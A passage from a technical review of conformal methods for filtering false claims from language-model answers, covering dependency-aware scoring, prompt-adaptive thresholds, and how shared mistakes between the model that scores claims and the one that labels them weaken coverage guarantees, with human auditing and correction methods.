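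Noh and colleagues tested a version in which each model sees the full list of claims before rating them. At a 90% target on the medical answers, retention stayed at 52% in the low-risk group, rose from 46% to 47% in the medium-risk group and fell from 41% to 38% in the high-risk group. They conclude that rating claims separately works well enough in practice. Their test is narrower than this conclusion, because the formula requires a model to assume that the other claims are true, and a model that sees them doesn't necessarily do so.

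They also tried averaging the scores, which MACI multiplies. This gave the same result in the low- and medium-risk groups at this target but lowered retention in the high-risk group from 41% to 36%. Multiplying therefore seems to matter mainly for answers with more signs of error.

MACI also depends on exchangeability. When Noh and colleagues calibrated it on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones, coverage in the three groups fell below the 90% target, to 82–88%. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of questions apart and resampled the calibration answers to resemble the test set. This raised coverage to 89–94% but reduced retention in the medium-risk group from 55% to 27%.

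### Steps that rely on earlier steps

In a mathematical solution, deleting one claim can make the next one impossible to follow. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a bus carrying 84 passengers, with men and women in a ratio of 5 to 9. An ordinary conformal filter deleted the step that adds 5 and 9 to get 14 parts, but kept the next step, which divides 84 by 14.

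Coherent factuality is a stricter standard that requires every claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims rely on which others. The filter removes claims that score below the threshold, then any claims that rely on them.

This second round of deletions can be expensive, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also use the graph in the score. In terms of the frequency score f, where higher means more reliable, the new score is

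s(c) = (1 − β) × f(c) + β × median of f over the claims that rely on c,

with β = 0.5. Those claims include ones that rely on c indirectly. The frequencies in the next table are invented to show the effect on the bus problem.

| Step | Frequency score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 9 = 14 parts | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 84/14 = 6 passengers per part | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 × 6 = 54 women | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 54 − 20 = 34 women after 20 get off | 1.0 | 1.0 |

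The first step has a low frequency because many solutions don't write it out. With a threshold of 0.6, filtering by frequency would delete the first step, and the graph rule would then delete the rest of the solution. Filtering by the new score keeps all four steps. The same adjustment could also keep a false step if the model often repeats the wrong consequences of that step.

Calibration works as before, except that the safe threshold is now the lowest one at and above which the remaining steps always form a coherent solution. The lower bound on coverage holds even if GPT-4o produces bad graphs, as long as the labels come from judging the remaining steps directly. Labeling every possible subset takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried labeling single claims and relying on the graph for the rest. On the MATH problems, thresholds from these single-claim labels still met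 the target when people judged the filtered solutions directly.

At 90% coverage on these problems, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept about 90% at roughly 90% coverage, but it used a weaker standard, requiring only that each claim be true by itself. The task was also relatively easy for a filter, since 72% of the answers had no errors before filtering. Rubin-Toles and colleagues chose β = 0.5 because it performed well among the values they tried, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new problems.

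Coherent text was also more useful as a starting point for a second attempt. When the model was asked to complete its filtered solutions at α = 0.05, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent solutions, but only to 26% with solutions from the ordinary filter.

The approach didn't transfer to biographies. Their graphs made no sense and contained loops, because a birthplace doesn't follow from a profession or vice versa. Links between claims therefore help with reasoning problems, where the original filter already kept most of the text, but offer little for biographies, which lose the most text.

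### Physical laws and rewritten steps

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends this approach to scientific text. Its system gives each step a risk score equal to the highest of three values. A rule-based check looks for violations such as energy appearing from nothing, a language model judges whether the step is plausible, and a third check compares the text with any equations and images. The second and third values have adjustable weights. Taking the highest value means one serious warning is enough to reject a step, whereas two good results could offset it in an average.

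The system builds the graph while it writes the answer. When it rejects a step, it generates a new continuation from the steps it has already accepted. Mo and colleagues report keeping 80% of claims at a 90% target on physics problems, compared with 65% for a filter that treats claims as independent.

The system replaces faulty steps as well as deleting them, so this isn't a clean comparison of scores. It makes an average of 2.16 attempts per problem and takes 53 seconds. The paper also gives two accuracies for GPT-4 on the same physics benchmark, 43.5% and 45.8%. Some passages, including one about a failed attempt on biographies, repeat Rubin-Toles and colleagues' wording, which makes it hard to tell which experiments are new. The result needs independent replication before a developer relies on it.

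### A different scale for each prompt

The remaining approach, from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, adjusts each claim's uncertainty based on the prompt rather than the other claims. A neural network estimates the uncertainty level at which a filter would usually have to stop for that kind of prompt, and the method divides each claim's uncertainty by this estimate.

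Suppose two claims both have an uncertainty of 0.30, where higher means more doubtful. One comes from a prompt about an invention, for which the network predicts 0.40, and the other from a prompt about an artwork, for which it predicts 0.20. Dividing each uncertainty by the prediction gives 0.75 and 1.50, so a filter with a calibrated limit of 1 keeps the invention claim and deletes the artwork claim. All claims in an answer share the same divisor, so the adjustment never changes their order within the answer.

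The next table shows four of the eight topics for Gemma 3 12B at an 80% target.

| Topic | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, adaptive | Claims kept, one threshold | Claims kept, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 19% | 11% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 12% | 17% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 15% | 19% |

Across all eight topics, the average distance between coverage and the target fell from 6.45 to 0.85 percentage points for Gemma and from 3.60 to 0.87 for Mistral 7B. A separate threshold for each topic did slightly better, at 0.50 and 0.33, but it requires knowing the topic of every new prompt. Cherian and colleagues' boosting method, which also used the topics, had average distances of 2.12 and 1.63.

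The total amount of text barely changed, with the average answer keeping 4.8 claims instead of 4.6 for Gemma and 3.7 with either method for Mistral. The adjustment deletes fewer claims on topics where the filter was too strict and more on topics where it was too lenient, so users who ask about artworks get fewer errors and less text. Coverage for a single topic also varied more across random splits, with a typical standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of 4.

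## What happens when the same model scores the claims and labels them?

All the coverage figures in the earlier sections depend on labels, which a language model supplied in most of the studies. Sometimes the same model also scored the claims. The error guarantee still holds then, but it only limits how often the labeler would find an error in a filtered answer, and the labeler can miss errors.

### What the guarantee promises

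The validity proof requires the same labeling process for the calibration answers and the new answer, but it doesn't require the labels to be correct. A 90% target therefore means that, for at least 90% of new answers, the labeler would accept every claim the filter keeps.

If a filtered answer contains a claim that is actually false, there are two possibilities. The labeler might reject at least one of the kept claims, which happens with probability at most α. Otherwise the labeler accepts them all, including the false one. Adding the two probabilities gives a bound:

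P(a false claim survives) ≤ α + P(the labeler wrongly accepts a kept claim).

Calibration controls only the first term. Suppose the target is 90% and the filter keeps ten claims per answer. If each kept claim that the labeler accepts has an independent 1% chance of being false, the share of answers without errors is about 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰, or 81%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

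| Accepted claims that are false | 5 claims kept | 10 claims kept | 20 claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| 1% | 86% | 81% | 74% |
| 5% | 70% | 54% | 32% |

Independent errors are close to the worst case here, because they spread the wrongly accepted claims over many answers. If those claims were all in the same 1% of answers, 89% of answers with ten claims would still be free of errors. Cherian and colleagues' labeling prompt includes the model's earlier verdicts on the same answer to keep the verdicts consistent, so one wrong verdict could lead to others, and some clustering is likely in their data.

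### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Random labeling mistakes usually make a filter stricter. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5's scene descriptions by flipping a random share of the calibration labels, recalibrating, and measuring errors against the original test labels. Their guarantee limits the average share of false claims among those kept to a target of 10%.

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average share of false claims | Empty answers |
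|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | under 0.1% | 77% |

True claims mislabeled as false raise the threshold. False claims mislabeled as true matter less, since most of them already have low scores. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a conformal method that decides when to trust a model's choice between two responses. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the method's error rate stayed below the 10% target, but it abstained more often.

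Neither experiment tests a labeler whose mistakes correlate with the score. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too low.

The nine calibration answers from the first section show how. Their safe thresholds were none, none, 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and at α = 0.2 the filter used 0.70. Now suppose the labeler believes the three highest-scoring false claims, at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The next false claims in those answers score 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, so the safe thresholds become

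none, none, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45.

The eighth value is now 0.35, so the new answer, with claims scored at 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.40, keeps all five claims instead of three. According to the labeler's verdicts, the new threshold removes every error from eight of the nine calibration answers, but it actually does so for only five.

### Why retention looks too good

Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between scores. As an extreme case, suppose the score is simply the labeler's verdict. Of 100 claims, 70 are true, and the labeler accepts all of those plus 5 of the 30 false ones. The filter keeps these 75 claims, so coverage and power are both 100% when measured against the labeler's labels, even though one in fifteen of the kept claims is false. With ten kept claims per answer and independent errors, about half of all answers would contain at least one false claim.

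A more accurate score might rank the five wrongly accepted claims at the bottom and keep only the 70 true ones. Because those five are labeled true, its measured power would be 93%, and a developer would choose the worse score. The score that copies the labeler also has an advantage when the labeler rejects a true claim. An independent score may rank that claim highly, which raises the threshold, while the copying score ranks it low and doesn't raise the threshold.

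### What a scorer and a labeler can share

Using one model for both jobs is only one way for mistakes to overlap.

| What they share | Mistakes they may have in common |
|---|---|
| The model | Gaps in its knowledge and its habits when reading a text |
| The model family | Misconceptions from overlapping training data |
| The prompt | The same reading of a vague instruction, such as whether an opinion counts as true |
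| The reference text | Errors and omissions in the text |

Two unrelated models can both accept an outdated claim if they read the same outdated text. A single model's scores and labels can share fewer errors if it scores from memory and labels with a reliable reference text.

Leakage is a separate problem that occurs when the score uses information that won't be available when the filter is in use. A score that compares each claim with the reference answer would do very well in a test, and its coverage would be valid there because it treats all the test answers alike. But a new user's question comes without a reference answer, so the developer would have to use a different score, and the calibrated threshold wouldn't apply to it.

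A scorer can read the same text as the labeler without leakage if it would also have that text when deployed. Chen and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions come close to leakage because their reference text was the passage that the dataset's annotators had marked as the long answer, which a deployed system might not find.

### Who scored and who labeled

The table lists the scorers and labelers in the main studies.

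| Study | Answers from | Scores from | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | The researchers, using Google |
| Cherian and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a reference answer or Wikipedia passages |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5-nano or open models | Open models or entailment models, mostly with the reference text | GPT-5-nano, with the same text |
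| Noh and colleagues, medical answers and biographies | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three open models, from memory | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a reference text |
| Noh and colleagues, ExpertQA | Six models | The same three open models | Human experts |
| Rehman and Yeh, multi-hop retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o-mini | An embedding model, with the retrieved passages | The model that wrote the answer, with the same passages and a reference answer |
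| Rehman and Yeh, agentic retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-6 Luna | An embedding model, with the retrieved passages | The model that wrote the answer |
| Atabuzzaman and colleagues | Five vision-language models | Mainly the model that wrote the answer | GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 |
| Emmenegger and colleagues, biographies | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4, with a Wikipedia article |

Only Cherian and colleagues used one language model to write the answers, score their claims and label them. This isn't fully circular, because the labeling step uses a reference text that the scoring step doesn't. GPT-3.5-Turbo may repeat a false vaccine schedule in all five samples, but it can still detect the mismatch when it compares the claim with the reference answer.

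The frequency score and the labels still both depend on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgment of whether a text supports a claim, so a tendency to overlook changed numbers could affect both. The reference answers can also come from a language model. In K-QA, one of the medical datasets, physicians wrote the reference answers for only 201 of the 1,077 questions. A language model wrote the rest, so a misconception common to both models could be labeled true.

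In Chen and colleagues' study, the bigger concern is that the labeler and most of the scorers read the same reference text. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano wrote both that text and the labels, and in most of the scoring experiments it also wrote the answers. To reduce the risk, the basic labeling prompt tells GPT-5-nano to mark ambiguous claims false, which shifts its mistakes toward marking true claims false, the safer error. Another version also reduces the risk by including the correct final answer, which the labeler can use to check the reference text.

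Noh and colleagues' main experiments have less overlap between scorer and labeler, since the scorers come from different developers than the labeler and see only the prompt and the claim. The ExpertQA labels come from a project in which 484 specialists in 32 fields wrote questions and checked the claims in the answers. MACI retains few claims on this dataset, but that doesn't show that model labels inflated the other results, because the questions and the answering models also differ.

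Rehman and Yeh's scores come from a small embedding model separate from the labeler, but the scores and labels can still be wrong about the same claim. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B gets a date from a passage wrong while writing an answer. It may make the same mistake when it labels the claim, and the embedding score will be high because the claim closely resembles the passage. Rehman and Yeh list correct labels among the assumptions behind the guarantee.

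Their design also raises the possibility of self-preference, a tendency of models to judge their own output too favorably. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than those of smaller models, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show favoritism. To measure self-preference, a developer could have a model label its own claims and those of other models, then compare how often it accepts false claims from each source. The false claims would need to be equally convincing, because a model's own errors may just be harder for it to detect.

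### Do different models make different mistakes?

Switching to another company's model may help less than expected. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when judging which of two responses is better. They marked each model as right or wrong on every pair and computed the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

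On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with trusted answers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a larger group that included three Gemini models, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different providers (0.42) as within the Gemini family (0.40).

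The errors of small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models, which is useful in an independent labeler. However, the open models were wrong on 34% of pairs, compared with 11% for the frontier models. We can estimate how often a second judge repeats a frontier model's mistake from these averages.

| Second judge | Own error rate | Correlation | Share of the frontier model's mistakes it repeats |
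|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from another provider | 11% | 0.42 | about 48% |
| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | about 43% |

The open model catches only slightly more of the frontier model's mistakes and makes three times as many of its own, so a low correlation alone does not make a model a good labeler.

The cause of the shared errors isn't clear. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for the open models, and the correlation among frontier models barely changed on RewardBench. Mistakes in the benchmark's own answers could also be a cause, since accurate judges all appear to err together when the official answer is wrong. Flipping up to 10% of the answers at random raised the correlation among ten open-model judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. Frontier models could be more sensitive to such mistakes, because if 4% of the answers were wrong, those cases could make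 up half of the apparent errors of a judge with 92% accuracy.

Choosing a preferred response is also a different task from checking a claim. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) covers something closer, a classification task whose labels include "contradiction". The average correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.39. Their votes contained about as much information as those of 2.18 independent judges, according to the formula

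effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in total, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. A developer who accepts a label because nine models agree on it could therefore still be wrong fairly often.

In about half of the cases where all nine judges failed, they wrongly chose "contradiction". A claim labeler that made the same mistake would reject too many true claims. The filter would then remove more text than necessary, but this mistake wouldn't let errors through.

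Labeling the claims with a different kind of model may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialized decision-making models as judges that grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors, even when they had explicit instructions about the wording that might have caused those errors. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including shared training data and unwritten grading conventions, but its data can't distinguish between them.

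The disagreements among Noh and colleagues' three scorers are more encouraging, because they suggest that models judging from memory may misjudge fairly different claims. The evidence on correlated errors therefore gives developers a reason to measure how much the errors overlap on the claims in question, but not a figure they can apply to every filter.

### How far to trust model labels

The main argument for model labels is that they save human labor. Cherian and colleagues collected 8,516 biographies. Noh and colleagues found an average of 27 claims per biography in a sample of them, which suggests a total of about 230,000 claims. If a person needed two minutes per claim, checking them all would take over 7,600 hours. Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labeled set of 150 answers would be too small to train a score.

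Model labels also agree with people's labels fairly often. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies. GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues had one person check 372 claims, and 86% of the verdicts matched GPT-5.4's.

These results support using a model for large experiments, and they also show that one person's label isn't a perfect standard. They don't show that the guarantee carries over to human judgment. The 200 claims contained 47 disagreements between GPT-5-nano and the first student, 46 with the second, and 54 between the students. If all the verdicts were true or false, the number of claims on which both students opposed the model is

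(47 + 46 − 54)/2 ≈ 20.

(The exact result is 19.5, so at least one claim probably had a missing or different kind of verdict.) The students jointly contradicted the model on about 10% of claims. If GPT-5-nano rejected a true claim in all of these cases, the main effect would be that the filter removes too much text. If it accepted a false claim in half of them, about 5% of all claims would be false but labeled as true, and a score with the same errors would lead the filter to keep them.

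An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The relevant number is the share of false claims among those the labeler accepts and the filter keeps, which a random sample of all claims measures poorly.

### Auditing with people

A developer can measure how often errors remain by having people check a random sample of filtered answers. Checking whole answers works better than checking scattered claims because it estimates true coverage directly. With 200 answers, the standard error is about 2 percentage points when coverage is 90%. If people instead check 300 independent kept claims and find no errors, the share of false claims is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But even a 1% share lowers coverage from a 90% target to 81% for answers with ten claims.

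People can also label the final calibration set while a model labels the much larger set used to train or choose the score. The score may then reproduce the model's mistakes, but calibration adjusts the threshold for them, because people label a false claim as false even when the model accepted it. The guarantee is again defined by the human labels.

Calibration doesn't require a human label for every claim. An answer's safe threshold depends only on its highest-scored false claim, so a person can check claims from the highest score down and stop at the first false one. For a biography with 27 claims, six of them false, this takes an average of four checks if the claims are in random order. A good score requires more checks because it ranks false claims lower. The person should not know that the list is sorted, since that could influence the verdicts. The partial labels work only for the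 score used to sort the claims, and they can't be used to measure power.

### Choosing a more independent labeler

If people can't label enough answers, the next best option is to have a second model label them using separate evidence. The separate evidence probably matters more than the choice of provider, because different providers' models made similar errors. For example, the scorer might read the passages the system retrieved, while the labeler reads a curated reference page that the scorer never sees. The labeler should also receive a different prompt, with explicit rules for opinions, partial support and outdated facts.

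A model that both scores and labels claims may give a false claim a high score and then label it true. Using a more independent labeler can reduce this problem and also reveal it. A developer can calibrate with each labeler in turn on the same answers and compare the thresholds. If the threshold is much higher with the more independent labeler, the original labeler probably marked some high-scoring false claims as true. The threshold could also rise because the new labeler rejects more true claims, so people should check the claims on which the two disagree.

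### Correcting for label errors

Given the bound, a simple correction is to calibrate at a stricter error level, which leaves room for the labeler's mistakes. In the example with ten kept claims, the labeler wrongly accepts at least one claim in 9.6% of answers. A total error limit of 10% would leave only 0.4% for α, which requires at least 249 calibration answers and would probably remove most of the text. The requirement may be less severe, because deleting more claims also gives the labeler fewer chances to be wrong. But if the scorer gives its highest scores to the false claims that the labeler accepts, raising the threshold removes those claims last.

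Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct an estimate based on many model labels. Rehman and Yeh mention ARES, a system that uses it to estimate the quality of retrieval-augmented generation. For a claim filter with a fixed threshold, the corrected error rate is

model's error rate on all answers + (human error rate − model's error rate) on the audited answers.

Suppose a model finds errors in 8% of 2,000 filtered answers. People check another 200 and find errors in 30 (15%), while the model finds errors in 14 of the same 200 (7%). The corrected estimate is 8% + 15% − 7%, or 16%, twice the model's figure.

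The model labels add more precision when they match the human ones more often. If the two sets of flagged answers in this example have only ten in common, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, no better than using the 200 human-checked answers alone. If the model had flagged 28 of the 30 flawed answers, no correct ones, and 14% of the larger set, the standard error would fall to about 1 point. A labeler that shares many of the scorer's mistakes therefore saves little human work.

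This correction estimates the error rate at one threshold. To choose a threshold with it, a developer would have to compare many candidates and allow for the chance that one looks good by luck. Its usual confidence intervals are also approximate, whereas calibration on human labels gives an exact guarantee even with a small sample.
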